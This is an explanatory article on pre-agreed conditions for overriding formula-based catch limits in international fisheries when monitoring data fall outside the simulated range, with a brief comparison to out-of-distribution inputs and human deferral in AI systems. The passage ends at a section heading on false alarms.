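# Pre-agreed conditions for overriding automated decisions when data fall outside the tested range

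## What is a pre-agreed override condition, and why have one?

A pre-agreed override condition is a written statement of when people may set aside the output of an automated rule. Its drafters settle it before anyone knows what the rule will recommend in a given year. The most explicit versions are in fisheries, where several international bodies set catch limits by formula and describe the "exceptional circumstances" in which the formula's output need not apply. River management, wildlife management and AI decision systems face the same problem, because designers can test an automated rule only on a limited range of conditions, and real conditions sometimes fall outside that range.

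A recent case comes from the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), the intergovernmental body that limits the catch of this species. In 2019 it adopted a formula called the Cape Town Procedure, which has three inputs: estimates of the number of two-year-old fish from genetic tagging, estimates of the adult population from close relatives found among sampled fish, and the catch rate of Japanese longline vessels (CCSBT, 2025). The commission's scientific committee also checks these numbers every year for signs of exceptional circumstances. The catch rate for 2025 was high, and the committee advised that this constituted exceptional circumstances. The commission had this advice when it agreed on a limit of 23,647 tonnes for 2027–2029, according to CCSBT.

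An updated assessment looked encouraging, if anything. It put the stock at 28% of its initial reproductive output, compared with 23% in the 2023 assessment, though the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably. But a formula that uses a catch rate tends to set a larger catch limit when the rate rises, and its designers can vouch for that response only across the values they simulated.

### From an index to a catch limit

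The total allowable catch (TAC) is the most that fishers may take from a stock in a stated period. Nobody can count the fish, so scientists rely on abundance indices, which are yearly numbers that they assume rise and fall with the size of the stock. An index can come from a survey by ship or aircraft, or from catch per unit effort (CPUE), the catch for a given amount of fishing, which jumped in the tuna case. The assumption can fail, because CPUE will rise if vessels get better at finding fish, even when the stock has not changed.

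A management procedure is an agreed formula for calculating a total allowable catch (TAC) from specified monitoring data. The definition in *Tips and tricks in designing management procedures* (Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth, 2007) also requires simulation trials to have shown that the formula and its data perform robustly under uncertainty.

The formula itself can be short. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has one for Atlantic bluefin, which ICCAT (2023) sets out in full. It combines five indices for each side of the ocean, gives more weight to the steadier ones, and averages the result over three years. Leaving aside a term that damps changes, the core is

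TAC = k × J

where J is the averaged index and k is a constant for that side of the ocean. Below a threshold value of J the multiplier shrinks, so that the fishery takes a smaller share of a depleted stock. Caps then hold the change from one three-year period to the next to 20% upwards or 35% downwards.

Management strategy evaluation tests such a formula on simulated fisheries. Douglas Butterworth, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town who has worked on many of these procedures, describes the method in an appendix to *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures* (2008), his review of how they fare in practice. The test starts with an operating model, which simulates a fish stock and its fishery. The model generates the data that real monitoring would yield, including errors. The formula calculates a TAC from those data, without access to the true state of the simulated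 stock. The model then removes the catch, moves forward a year and generates new data. After 10 to 20 simulated years, for most fish, the testers record the average catch and how many fish remain. They repeat the run, typically 100 times, with fresh random noise, and then repeat the whole process on other operating models that represent different but plausible ideas about the stock.

Scientists choose how many operating models to include. For South African hake, Rademeyer and colleagues describe a core set of 24, covering every combination of two upper bounds on natural mortality, three assumptions about the mix of species in catches before 1978, and four bounds on how strongly the number of young fish depends on the number of spawners. For Atlantic bluefin tuna, ICCAT's scientists ran each candidate procedure through 48 operating models, with 48 simulations of 30 years on each model, for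 a total of 2,304 simulations.

These runs define the tested range, the conditions under which the designers showed that the procedure worked before it was adopted. A common way to set the limits of this range is a prediction interval, which contains a stated share of the simulated values, often 95%. An index outside the interval is a reason to investigate but does not prove failure, because about one value in twenty will fall outside a 95% interval even when the models are good.

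### Why governments tie their own hands

Without a formula, members negotiate each catch limit from scratch. Scientists agree on a "best" assessment of the stock, apply a target to it and recommend a TAC, which the delegates then argue over. In the preamble to Recommendation 23-07, which contains the bluefin formula, ICCAT's members recalled that they had often had difficulty deciding the TAC from scientific advice, and that their scientists had struggled to give robust advice because of poor data and other uncertainties. At the International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose scientists developed the procedure approach about three decades ago, consensus on a catch limit had been nearly impossible. Butterworth (2021), in *Management Procedures. Why has implementation been so slow?*, attributes this partly to disputes over which assessment was best. Butterworth's lecture slides (2017) list "lengthy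 haggling" among the faults of the older method, along with assessments that swing from year to year and neglect of longer-term trade-offs.

A formula moves the haggling over TACs to an earlier stage rather than ending it. Industry representatives and conservation groups know that the choice of operating models will shape the TACs of the next few years, and Butterworth reports that they fight hard over it. South African officials have sometimes set a procedure's parameters so that the TAC barely changed in the procedure's first year, as a "sweetener" to win agreement. In return, the parties get security, because accepting the formula means accepting the increases and cuts that follow from it, and an interest group that wants a different TAC next season has a much harder time getting one.

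The best evidence in this early literature that decision-makers keep to such a commitment comes from South Africa, where from the late 1990s they changed the formulas' recommendations only when new scientific information justified it. Butterworth is wary of this record because the government and the industry were preoccupied during that decade with who would hold fishing rights, and left the question of how much fish there was to share to scientific working groups. By 2008 he saw signs that this deference was ending. The South African record therefore shows only that a formula can bind decision-makers while political attention is elsewhere.

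### Why the formula still needs an exit

Butterworth compares a management procedure to an autopilot. In principle it can keep setting TACs indefinitely, because feedback corrects its errors. When the indices fall, the TAC falls, even if the designers misjudged how productive the stock is. But designers test the strength of that feedback on simulated stocks that behave roughly as real stocks have in the past. A real stock may behave in ways the designers did not anticipate, so people need a way to override the procedure.

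Designers could make exceptions rarer by testing the formula against a wider range of simulated futures. Butterworth recounts that exceptional circumstances arose in the major South African fisheries more often than their scientists had predicted, and that Kolody and colleagues, writing about the southern bluefin work, worried that frequent exceptions would damage the credibility of management procedures. They raised the option of widening the range. Butterworth objects that a formula that has to work across a wider range will be more cautious, so it will almost certainly set lower total allowable catches (TACs) at the start. The industry will then ask why the designers widened the range by this much and not by half as much, and there is no good answer. He would rather base the range on past behaviour and accept more exceptions in order to get a formula that everyone agrees to.

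An override condition also makes the formula easier to accept. Companies that have invested in vessels and factories hesitate to bind themselves to one calculation for many years, but are more willing to do so if they are promised regular reviews and a way out in emergencies. *Why a management procedure approach?* (Butterworth, 2007) lists inflexibility after adoption among the complaints against management procedures.

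The risk of an override condition is that anyone who dislikes this year's total allowable catch (TAC) can use the condition to try to change it. Butterworth would therefore require compelling evidence that a deviation is necessary before anyone even considers one. The main thing to prove is that the stock has left the tested range, which depends on the stock and the simulations, not on whether the TAC is too low to keep a factory open.

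### Overriding, tinkering and revising

Overriding a formula means setting aside its output in a particular case and deciding on something else, while revising it means changing it for all later years. CCSBT revised its formula in 2019, replacing one that depended on an aerial survey that had stopped the year before.

Overriding a formula is easily confused with revising it. A CCSBT workshop in 2004 put both into a single flowchart, which *Metarules and Implementation* (Basson and Polacheck, 2005) split into two. (The workshop used "metarule" to mean a rule that specifies beforehand what should happen in unexpected circumstances.) According to the paper, new knowledge about a stock is grounds for revision, which takes two or three years while the existing formula stays in force. An override is justified only when following the formula would be inadvisable or too risky, so that someone must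 act on the total allowable catch (TAC) at once.

Basson and Polacheck wanted to prevent tinkering, where people slightly raise or lower an output because it looks a little wrong. Any single adjustment may be sensible, but the simulations tested the formula as written, and a formula that people keep adjusting may perform quite differently. To deter tinkering, they suggested that where the stock was in danger, the formula's TAC would become an upper limit and an override would have to cut it by some minimum, for example 25%. They doubted that an override should ever raise a TAC. If the stock really had grown, the formula's next run would reflect that, and southern bluefin live long enough that the fishery would lose little by waiting.

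A compulsory 25% cut conflicts with Butterworth's advice that catch rules should be continuous, including at the point where exceptional circumstances begin. Butterworth warns that if a slightly lower abundance estimate brings a much lower TAC, people will argue endlessly about the estimate. Drafters seem to be choosing between haggling over small adjustments and haggling over which side of a line the stock is on.

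### The four parts of an override provision

An override provision needs a trigger, a decision-maker, a fallback and a way to return to the rule. ICCAT's provision for Atlantic bluefin and South Africa's 2008 rule for sardine define these four elements very differently.

The trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires either an override or a review of whether to make one. ICCAT's triggers require only a review, in which its scientists must work out whether the advice should change. In the sardine rule, a biomass estimate below a set threshold requires a different calculation, with no further review. Either kind of trigger can produce a false alarm, where the condition is met although the rule still works, or a missed alarm, where the rule does not work but the condition is not met.

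Some unexpected situations can be handled within the formula, without an override condition. Basson and Polacheck preferred to deal with missing data this way, for instance by calculating the total allowable catch from the previous year's data and subtracting a fixed penalty. The International Whaling Commission's procedure similarly reduces the catch limit the longer the whalers' governments go without a new survey.

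At ICCAT, scientists determine whether exceptional circumstances exist and advise on options, and the member governments choose what to do. The sardine rule doesn't require anyone to decide, because the parties chose the response when they adopted the rule.

The fallback applies once the rule is overridden, and it may be a fixed action, a second formula or a human decision. The sardine rule switches to a second formula, under which the TAC falls with the square of the biomass and the usual limits on yearly cuts no longer apply. ICCAT relies on a human decision backed by a fixed action. If the scientists advise that a decline warrants action and the governments cannot agree on any, the TAC drops by 10% for the following year. Without a default like this, a deadlock would leave in place the TAC that the scientists had warned against.

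Drafters give the least attention to how to end an override and return to the normal rule. Under the sardine rule, the ordinary calculation resumes automatically when the biomass estimate rises above the threshold. ICCAT limits its 10% cut to one year and asks its scientists whether the existing formula can continue, with or without adjustment. Basson and Polacheck proposed a size for the cut but did not specify when it should end.

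### Where the provisions came from

The International Whaling Commission was early to set such conditions. The 1999 version of its specification for baleen whales included some provisions for deviating from the formula and a review every five years. Because of its moratorium on commercial whaling, the commission had still not applied the procedure by 2008, although Norway used a variant for minke whales.

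The fuller protocols grew out of the southern bluefin discussions of 2004 and 2005, and South African scientists adopted them almost at once. They already had numerical thresholds for sardine and anchovy. In June 2004 a working group approved a new operational management procedure (OMP) for that fishery, on condition of further tests of the levels that would count as exceptional. *Exceptional Circumstances in OMP-04* (Cunningham and Butterworth, 2004) reported those tests. For hake, *Draft Proposed Procedures for Deviating from the Hake OMP Output* (Butterworth, 2005) adapted CCSBT's text. A year later, *Proposed Procedures for Deviating from the Hake OMP Output* (Butterworth, 2006) generalised it into a template for all future South African procedures.

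CCSBT, meanwhile, had suspended its own formula after evidence emerged that fishers had substantially under-reported catches for 10 to 20 years. South African fisheries were therefore using a text written for tuna while CCSBT itself had no formula in use. Butterworth and Rademeyer (2010), in *Proposed Amendments to "Exceptional Circumstances" Rules for the OMP*, expanded the South African version with checks that the hake industry had asked for and others that the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, required for renewal of its label. By 2008 ICCAT and the bodies responsible for Antarctic krill and for Greenland halibut in the north-west Atlantic were also planning procedures. Wilson et al. (2023) describe a growing number of international and national agencies taking this approach.

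### The counterparts in AI

Three terms from AI correspond roughly to parts of this scheme. An out-of-distribution input differs in source or pattern from the system's training and test data; for example, a scan may come from a type of machine that no hospital in the training set owned. Such an input resembles an index outside the tested range. An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which an automated system is designed to work. It amounts to a tested range that the manufacturer declares in advance. In deferral, the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, which combines a trigger with a human fallback. The correspondence is loosest on time, because a fisheries committee can spend months on one odd number, whereas an automated car may have seconds. The car's designers therefore have to build the trigger into the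 machine and have a fallback ready beforehand.

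## What do fisheries agreements say about when a catch rule may be set aside?

Most agreements on exceptional circumstances follow the same outline. Once a year, scientists compare the latest data with what the formula's designers simulated. If something does not fit, they judge how serious it is and advise the member governments on whether to keep the formula's TAC. The agreements differ in how precisely they define a poor fit and in what happens to the TAC if the governments cannot agree on a response.

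Fisheries bodies have borrowed from each other in drafting these provisions. Preece, Williams and Hillary (2021), in *Consideration of Exceptional Circumstances processes in the IOTC*, reviewed the provisions of four other bodies before drafting a version for the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC). They found the texts very similar, differing mainly in how much detail they gave on choosing a response. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) was still discussing its provisions at the time. In its guidance for North Pacific albacore, WCPFC acknowledges that the criteria build on those of ICCAT and similar bodies.

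### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers fall into four groups: the stock or the fishery leaves the tested range, the formula's input data go missing or change, boats catch more than the TAC, or scientists learn something that undermines the operating models.

The usual sign that a stock has left the tested range is an index outside the band of simulated values. For southern bluefin tuna, CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* gives the examples of a gene-tagging estimate of young fish or a catch rate falling outside the 95% prediction interval. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) uses a narrower 90% band for Greenland halibut in the protocol it adopted for 2025 to 2034 (NAFO, 2024). Values above the band count as well as values below it. Scientists can also compare a full stock assessment with the simulations. ICCAT (2021) requires this every six to seven years for North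 Atlantic albacore, and a single year of estimated biomass or fishing mortality outside the simulated range is enough to count as a sign that the stock has left the tested range.

Fishing conditions can move outside the tested range even if the stock stays within it. The albacore formula in WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure for South Pacific Albacore* (2025) controls only catches south of 10°S. Its designers assumed that other fleets would take 18,000 tonnes a year in the eastern Pacific and 9,667 tonnes between the equator and 10°S. If those catches grow well beyond these levels, the stock can decline even if the formula works as designed, so WCPFC lists such growth as a possible exceptional circumstance.

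New gear can have a similar effect. Bromhead, Preece and colleagues (2026), in *Consideration of Exceptional Circumstances for the Swordfish MP 2026*, point to the meka-ring, a longline gear for swordfish that has appeared in the Atlantic and Pacific. Very preliminary reports suggest that it raises catch rates. If boats in the Indian Ocean adopt it, it could distort the catch rate that IOTC's swordfish formula uses to measure the stock.

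Missing data matter less to a formula that averages several indices, because it can skip one. Some agreements therefore limit how much data can be missing. For Greenland halibut, which has five surveys, NAFO treats it as an exceptional circumstance if any one survey is missing more than two values in five years, or if more than two surveys are missing from the latest year. For North Atlantic albacore, the circumstances are exceptional if two of the five catch-rate series have gone two years without an update. CCSBT sets no numerical limit, and a gap counts only if it prevents scientists from calculating a TAC in the way they tested. A single year without gene-tagging data does not prevent this, because the formula gives that year zero weight in a five-year average.

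Data can also become unreliable while they are still being collected. IOTC's swordfish index comes from Japanese longliners in the north-west Indian Ocean, where Japanese fishing has been declining. Scientists can still calculate the index, but from a shrinking amount of fishing, and Bromhead and colleagues asked the commission's billfish specialists to check whether this now warrants concern. ICCAT's albacore protocol has a trigger for this problem, which applies when two or more data series no longer reflect abundance.

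Catches above the TAC can be a reason to set the rule aside because the simulations assumed that boats would take roughly what the formula allowed. The tolerated overrun can be taken directly from the tests. For albacore, scientists simulated catches up to 20% away from the limit and found that the management objective was still met, according to the European Union's explanatory note on its draft of the measure, which ICCAT (2021) circulated. The members then set the trigger at an overrun of more than 20%. NAFO's scientists tested a 10% overrun for halibut, but the protocol leaves them to judge whether a gap between catches and the TAC is exceptional.

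Governments can prevent overruns of the TAC, unlike the other triggers. For that reason, Japan, the United States and Mexico left overruns off the main list in their 2026 proposal to the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC). Under IATTC's *Interim Pacific Bluefin Tuna Management Procedure* (2026), as proposed, governments would deduct the excess from the limits for the following two years. Scientists would consider whether an overrun was exceptional only if catches in the eastern Pacific exceeded the limit in consecutive years. NAFO is stricter about governments' actions, and treats setting a TAC that did not come from the formula as an exceptional circumstance even if no other trigger has occurred.

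New knowledge can undermine a formula even if nothing has changed in the sea. For example, studies might show that albacore grow, mature or die at rates substantially different from those in the operating models. ICCAT counts such a study only after its scientific committee has accepted it as the new reference. For bluefin, evidence of untested dynamics must also be consequential enough to meaningfully affect the advice on the total allowable catch.

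The protocol for North Atlantic swordfish in ICCAT (2025) also covers the opposite case, in which conditions included in the simulations are no longer plausible. A catch rule may be more cautious than necessary if designers tuned it to protect the stock in a scenario that scientists have since ruled out.

Six agreements compare as follows:

| Stock and source | Stock or fishery outside the tested range | Data missing or changed | Catch above the TAC | New knowledge | Response if the formula's TAC should not stand |
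|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic bluefin, ICCAT | Either combined index outside the 2.5–97.5 percentile range | Three or more of ten indices missing in one year, or two or more missing in consecutive years | 20% or more, on either side of the ocean | Evidence of untested dynamics that would meaningfully affect the TAC | Governments decide; 10% cut if scientists advise action on a decline and governments cannot agree |
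| North Atlantic albacore, ICCAT | A catch-rate series, biomass or fishing mortality outside the 2.5–97.5 percentile range in any year | Two or more of five series without an update for two years, or no longer reflecting abundance; catch data unavailable or substantially unreported | More than 20% | Substantially different growth, maturity or natural mortality | 20% cut unless scientists advise that there is a sufficient basis to deviate |
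| Southern bluefin, CCSBT | For example, gene tagging or catch rate outside the 95% interval | Gaps that prevent calculation of a TAC | Any excess is part of the yearly review | Knowledge with an appreciable effect on the operating models | Governments decide on advice; a change of at least x%, with x from an urgent assessment |
| Greenland halibut, NAFO | Composite index outside the 90% band; single surveys and numbers of four-year-olds by expert judgement | More than two values missing from a survey in five years, or more than two of five surveys missing from the latest year | Expert judgement | No separate criterion | A review, which may include an updated assessment |
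| South Pacific albacore, WCPFC | For example, persistent low recruitment, or biomass "substantially outside" the simulations | Gaps that prevent scientists from running the formula | Catch or effort outside "an acceptable range" | Knowledge with an appreciable effect on the operating models | High severity may bring new limits; low severity may bring an early review |
| Indian Ocean swordfish, Bromhead and colleagues | Changes in the stock or fishery beyond those tested; a 90% interval for stock status | Changed or missing inputs | Catch above or below the TAC | New knowledge about the stock or its biology | Research or management action, with no fixed amount |

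### The Atlantic bluefin protocol, step by step

Each year, ICCAT's scientists update the ten bluefin indices and recalculate the combined index for each side of the Atlantic. The trigger is met if either combined index falls below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile of the simulated values. A single unusual survey does not meet the trigger unless it moves a combined index outside that range. The albacore protocol tests each catch-rate series separately, which makes a false alarm more likely.

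The trigger for missing data depends on how many indices are missing, regardless of their weight. By the weights ICCAT lists for the western Atlantic, the Japanese longline index and the Canadian index from south-west Nova Scotia together make up more than half of the total. Losing both in one year would not activate the trigger, but losing three low-weight indices would, because the threshold for a single year is three. The flaw is probably small, since the formula's three-year average softens the loss of a single year and the trigger would activate if the same two indices were missing for a second year. Still, the number of missing indices can be a poor measure of what concerned the drafters, which was whether the formula had enough information.

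For catches, the threshold is an overrun of 20% or more in either the eastern or the western area. ICCAT's members added a note that smaller overruns could do as much harm as under any other method of setting a total allowable catch, and that governments should keep mechanisms to prevent them. Without the note, a delegation might treat overruns below 20% as permitted.

A trigger opens a review but does not by itself cancel the TAC. If the scientists find that the circumstances are exceptional but the formula still works, the TAC stands for the rest of the three-year period. They propose alternatives only if they conclude that the circumstances rule out the formula or make its TAC inadvisable.

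Their advice must then cover the catch for the coming year, the future of the formula, and whether they need a stock assessment or some other method in the meantime. For the coming year, they may suggest keeping the TAC, cutting it by various percentages, or raising it. The albacore protocol, which is two years older, does not mention increases.

Governments must adopt the formula's TAC unless the scientific committee identifies exceptional circumstances, and they cannot start this process themselves. Similarly, only CCSBT's scientific committee may evaluate whether to invoke the provisions, and only on information it has reviewed at its own meeting. A delegation therefore cannot use new evidence to request an exception at the annual meeting.

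### How CCSBT judges severity

CCSBT relies on a schedule and a sequence of decisions rather than a table of thresholds. Every year, its scientific committee asks whether anything has affected the formula's inputs, whether the stock is behaving substantially differently from the 2019 operating models, whether fishing operations have changed substantially, and whether catches and other removals have exceeded the TAC. Every three years, the committee also carries out an in-depth stock assessment and compares the result with the simulated stocks.

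Every six years it also reviews the formula's performance and decides whether the stock is on course to rebuild or whether a new formula is needed. The assessments and reviews never fall in a year when the formula produces a new TAC, which makes it harder for anyone to compare a fresh assessment with the formula's output and demand whichever suits them better.

If the committee finds evidence of exceptional circumstances, it must judge their severity in the same year. It considers, for example, how far the catch rate lies outside the tested range and, where possible, works out the effect on the formula's performance. Under CCSBT's flowchart, the next step depends mainly on whether the circumstances are severe enough to require immediate action on the TAC. If they are not, the formula's TAC stands, and the committee may recommend collecting more data or reviewing the formula early.

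Severity needs a separate judgement because equally unusual data can be harmless or dangerous. Preece and colleagues compare two cases. Exceptionally high recruitment (the number of young fish joining the stock) is outside the tested range but likely to help the stock, and it doesn't affect the total allowable catch (TAC) if the formula doesn't use recruitment data. An exceptionally low catch rate may be a sign of trouble, and it is used directly to calculate the TAC.

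When the TAC needs to change, the metarules restrict the direction. If the danger is that the TAC is too high, the formula's output "should be an upper bound", so the governments can only set a lower TAC. If the danger is that it is too low, the output "could be a minimum". This wording is weaker, but it allows an override to raise the TAC, which Basson and Polacheck had doubted should ever happen.

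The change must also be at least x%. CCSBT has not set x in advance, and its value depends on an urgent new assessment. If the formula gave 20,000 tonnes, the stock looked to be in danger, and the assessment led to an x of 15, the new limit could be no higher than 17,000 tonnes.

Leaving x open lets the response fit the problem, whereas a fixed 25%, the example Basson and Polacheck gave, might not. But a fixed minimum deters tinkering because everyone knows in advance that small changes aren't allowed. If x comes from an assessment made during the dispute, a government that wants a 3% cut can argue for an x of 3. The members are then back to arguing over whose assessment is best, which the formula was supposed to end.

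CCSBT therefore relies on an explicit ban on using the metarules for "tinkering". The committee may override the formula only when applying its TAC would be "highly risky or highly inappropriate". WCPFC and the Pacific bluefin proposal use almost the same words. Preece and colleagues report that, up to 2021, CCSBT's scientists had never used the guidance on changing a TAC. This may be because the ban works, or because no circumstance had been severe enough to test it.

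### What replaces the formula's TAC

ICCAT is unusual in specifying what happens when its members fail to act. For Atlantic bluefin, if members deadlock over a decline in the stock, an automatic 10% cut follows. The cut applies only in the area where the stock has declined, and only after the scientists have found that exceptional circumstances make the formula's total allowable catch inadvisable.

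The albacore protocol of 2021 has a harsher default. Once the scientists find that the formula's TAC is inadvisable, the governments must cut it by 20% for the following year unless the scientists advise that there is a sufficient basis to do otherwise. The cut applies even if the governments are not deadlocked and the stock is not in decline. Read literally, the provision would require a cut even after a surprisingly high index, if the scientists rejected the formula's TAC and offered no grounds for an alternative. The bluefin drafters avoided this by tying the cut to a decline. When ICCAT (2023) raised the albacore TAC, it amended only the paragraphs on catch limits and left the 20% default in place.

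Neither default is severe compared with the cuts the formulas can make. The bluefin formula can cut a TAC by 35% from one three-year period to the next without any emergency, and the albacore formula can cut one by 20% while the stock is healthy. A small default also leaves governments with a reason to block larger cuts. Suppose the scientists advise a 30% cut in bluefin catches, and one government can block agreement and wants to protect its fleet next year. Deadlock would cut its catch by 10% instead of 30%, whereas without the default it would not cut the catch at all.

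Other commissions leave the response to discretion. WCPFC's scientists may recommend new limits on catch or fishing effort if they judge the severity of the exceptional circumstances to be high, and an early review of the formula if they judge it to be low. Under the IOTC guidelines, scientists first determine whether exceptional circumstances exist, then assess their effect on the formula's objectives, and finally identify any research or management action. Preece and colleagues observe that most commissions do not specify how to calculate an adjusted total allowable catch, because they prefer other responses.

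NAFO's *Recommendation from the FC Working Group on Greenland Halibut Management Strategy Evaluation* (2011) put those responses in a fixed order for members to consider. The first was to keep the formula and perhaps order more research. The second was to review the formula early while still applying its output. The last resort was to set a different catch limit and revise the formula. The recommendation did not limit how long members could stay on the earlier steps while a stock fell.

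The 2024 protocol replaced this text with a decision tree and a review. A NAFO working group agreed that the scientists could carry out an "update" assessment in any year with exceptional circumstances. This assessment reruns the models that members have already agreed on, with new data but no other changes (NAFO 2024). Alternative assumptions must wait for a full assessment. This restriction leaves much less room for argument than CCSBT's blank x, though it helps little if the agreed models are themselves the problem.

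### Emergency formulas inside the rule

South Africa's emergency formula for sardine is steeper than the ordinary one, but it also lifts the usual limits on yearly cuts, which may matter as much. Most management procedures restrict how fast a TAC can fall so that companies can plan. For Greenland halibut the limit is 10% a year, so halving the catch takes seven years. For South Pacific albacore it is 5% per three-year period, so halving the catch takes 42 years. When the albacore stock is badly depleted, WCPFC's formula sets the catch at 10,293 tonnes, less than a fifth of the 56,096 tonnes it sets at ordinary stock levels. Under the limit on cuts, the first reduction from 56,096 tonnes could only bring the catch down to about 53,300 tonnes. Unless the members rewrite the measure, an override is the only quick way to reduce the catch, but WCPFC's override provision has neither a numerical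 trigger nor a default cut.

Other formulas relax their limits when a stock is in trouble. The 20% limit for North Atlantic albacore applies only while biomass is at or above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Below that level, the permitted fishing mortality falls steadily. At 40% of that level, it reaches a tenth of the rate that would give the maximum yield, which is just enough fishing to provide data for scientists. In the Pacific bluefin proposal, a 25% limit on changes no longer applies once the spawning stock falls below 7.7% of its unfished size. The Atlantic bluefin formula keeps its 35% limit on cuts even in its steeper section, where halving the index reduces the calculated catch to a quarter. A reduction of that size would therefore take several three-year periods.

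Scientists can test an emergency formula in the same simulations as the ordinary rule, which they can't do with a committee's decision. *Initial Tristan island exceptional circumstances rule development* (2022) describes an attempt to do this for the lobster fishery at Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic. Scientists considered four provisions, each of which would let the total allowable catch fall by more than 5% from one year to the next if the average catch rate of recent years dropped below a set level. They tested all four against three bad scenarios for the stock.

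At 5% a year, halving a TAC takes fourteen years, which explains the interest in an exception. A higher set level speeds the response to a real decline but also brings more deep cuts in years when the catch rate has dipped by chance. Simulation can quantify both effects. Scientists could also simulate the automatic cuts in ICCAT's protocol, but not the whole protocol, because no operating model predicts what several dozen governments will decide after they receive advice.

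An emergency formula covers only the emergency its designers foresaw, usually a low index. If new gear raised catch rates while a stock declined, a formula triggered by a low catch rate would never take effect.

### Open wording or fixed numbers

IOTC's scientists have disagreed about how precisely to define the circumstances in which a formula should not apply. In 2020 their methods working party asked that future resolutions contain "a precise definition". Preece and colleagues replied a year later that commissions leave these circumstances "intentionally broadly specified" so that scientists can address problems nobody anticipated. CCSBT gives the same reason for offering examples rather than a complete list. The meka-ring supports the case for broad wording, because a closed list of triggers would have covered this gear only if its drafter had known about it in advance.

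Fixed numerical criteria can also be met when nothing is wrong. When the NAFO working group recommended the new halibut protocol in August 2024, it already knew that recent gaps in one of the Spanish surveys would meet the criterion for missing data. The scientists' calculations indicated that the formula would still be appropriate without that survey. NAFO adopted the criteria anyway, so this one had been met before the protocol was in force. Meeting it leads to a review, so the mistake did little harm, but the fleet would have lost part of its catch if the protocol had required a cut instead.

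The argument for numerical limits is that they are harder to dispute when the result is unwelcome. WCPFC's examples use words such as "persistent", "substantially" and "significant", which a delegation can argue about if it wants a different TAC or wants the committee to ignore a bad year. A percentile also protects scientists from pressure in both directions, because they can point to a limit that the members accepted before anyone knew whom it would hurt. Preece and colleagues accept part of this argument. They recommend hard bounds, at 90% or 95%, for determining whether an index is outside the tested range, but leave other unusual results open to investigation.

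But some of these thresholds have a firmer basis than others. The albacore limit of 20% on excess catch matches a scenario that scientists had simulated. The other albacore figures had less support. ICCAT's members set a limit of two missing catch-rate series and, in the same measure, asked their scientists to work out how many series the formula needed. They also asked what percentage of underreporting should count, and used the word "substantially" in the meantime. The choice between 90% and 95% bands is a convention, but it affects the result. An index at the 4th percentile of its simulations would count as exceptional for Greenland halibut but not for Atlantic bluefin.

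The better protocols use numerical criteria to trigger a review and expert judgement to decide the outcome. NAFO's halibut text does this most openly, with one list of criteria that "constitute" exceptional circumstances and another that requires expert judgement. ICCAT has moved in the same direction. Its swordfish protocol has a table of indicators, but scientists may also use any other relevant information, and the members state that the protocol is not "a definitive set of criteria/responses". In exchange for this freedom, the members raised the standard of proof for exceptional circumstances to "compelling scientific evidence", and action should follow only when keeping the formula would be highly risky or highly inappropriate.

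That standard makes the override hard to misuse, but it also keeps the formula in force when the evidence is uncertain, as IOTC's swordfish case shows. The operating models treat Indian Ocean swordfish as a single stock, but genetic studies from 2020 and 2024 found some evidence of a division between north and south. If there are two stocks, a TAC that is safe for the whole ocean could still allow too much fishing on one of them. In 2025, IOTC's billfish working party thought this might be an exceptional circumstance. The methods working party decided the implications were too uncertain to say so and asked for samples from areas the studies had missed, including the northern gillnet fisheries and the eastern Indian Ocean. The formula's TAC of 30,527 tonnes a year for the whole ocean remained in place.

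## How do fisheries scientists tell that data have left the tested range?

An agreement can specify a 90% or 95% band, but someone still has to calculate its limits from the simulations. *Background to Management Performance and Auxilliary Indicators* (2021), part of the documentation for MERA, a program that helps managers choose and check procedures, reports that most exceptional circumstances protocols simply check whether each abundance index falls inside its band. Delegates can follow this check on one graph, but it regularly produces false alarms and can miss a real change for years.

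### The standard check

Scientists project each operating model forward from the year of adoption, with the procedure setting the catch as in the original tests. For every simulated year they turn the simulated stock into an index:

I = q × B × e^ε

Here B is the biomass, q is a constant that links biomass to the index, and ε is random observation error from sources such as where the survey ship happened to tow its net.

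Next they collect the simulated indices for one year from all the models, sort them, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining values span the 95% prediction interval for that year. With the 2,304 simulations that ICCAT's scientists ran for Atlantic bluefin, the interval's limits would lie near the 58th value from each end of the sorted list. When the real index arrives, the scientists check whether it falls between these limits.

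Suppose, for example, that the simulated stocks vary around their median with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, and that observation error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, so the 95% interval runs from 49% to 203% of the median. An index at the median would have to fall by about half to leave the interval. If the scientists left out observation error, the interval would shrink to 56–180%, and about 10% of readings would fall outside it even if the models were correct, twice the intended 5%.

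In August 2025, Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A Check of Operating Model Predictions*, carried out this comparison for southern bluefin tuna. The Japanese longline catch rate for 2024 "barely" lay within the 95% interval that the operating models had given in 2019. The gene-tagging estimate of two-year-old fish in 2023 lay within its interval too, as did the number of tag matches behind it. Takahashi and Itoh concluded that the inputs gave no evidence of exceptional circumstances. (It was the following year's catch rate that CCSBT's scientific committee judged exceptional.)

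Two problems made that check less reliable than the description above implies. In 2022 scientists replaced the catch-rate series, which came from a core group of vessels, with one that covers all vessels and uses a different statistical method. The 2019 interval was calculated for the old series, so the change of method could explain part of any gap between the reading and the prediction. For the close-relative data, Takahashi and Itoh could not retrieve the 2019 simulations and used the operating model from the 2023 stock assessment instead. They argued that this was consistent with the 2019 model because the 2023 assessment showed the stock recovering as planned. But scientists had fitted the 2023 model to several more years of data, and a model tends to agree with data it was fitted to, so passing this test is weaker evidence than passing the original one.

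Some conditions assumed in the simulations have no index, so scientists compare the assumptions with whatever estimates they can find. CCSBT's operating models allowed for unreported catches by non-member fleets equal to 10% of the main longline catch, or about 1,063 tonnes at 2024 quotas. Average estimates for 2007 to 2020 are well below that, at 223 to 632 tonnes. However, the estimates stop in 2020 and the fishing effort behind them appears to be growing, so Takahashi and Itoh asked for an update. They also raised a "flag", a warning short of a trigger, about the Indonesian longline fleet. The models assume that it fishes mainly on the spawning ground, but its catches elsewhere have grown considerably since 2021.

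### More indices, more false alarms

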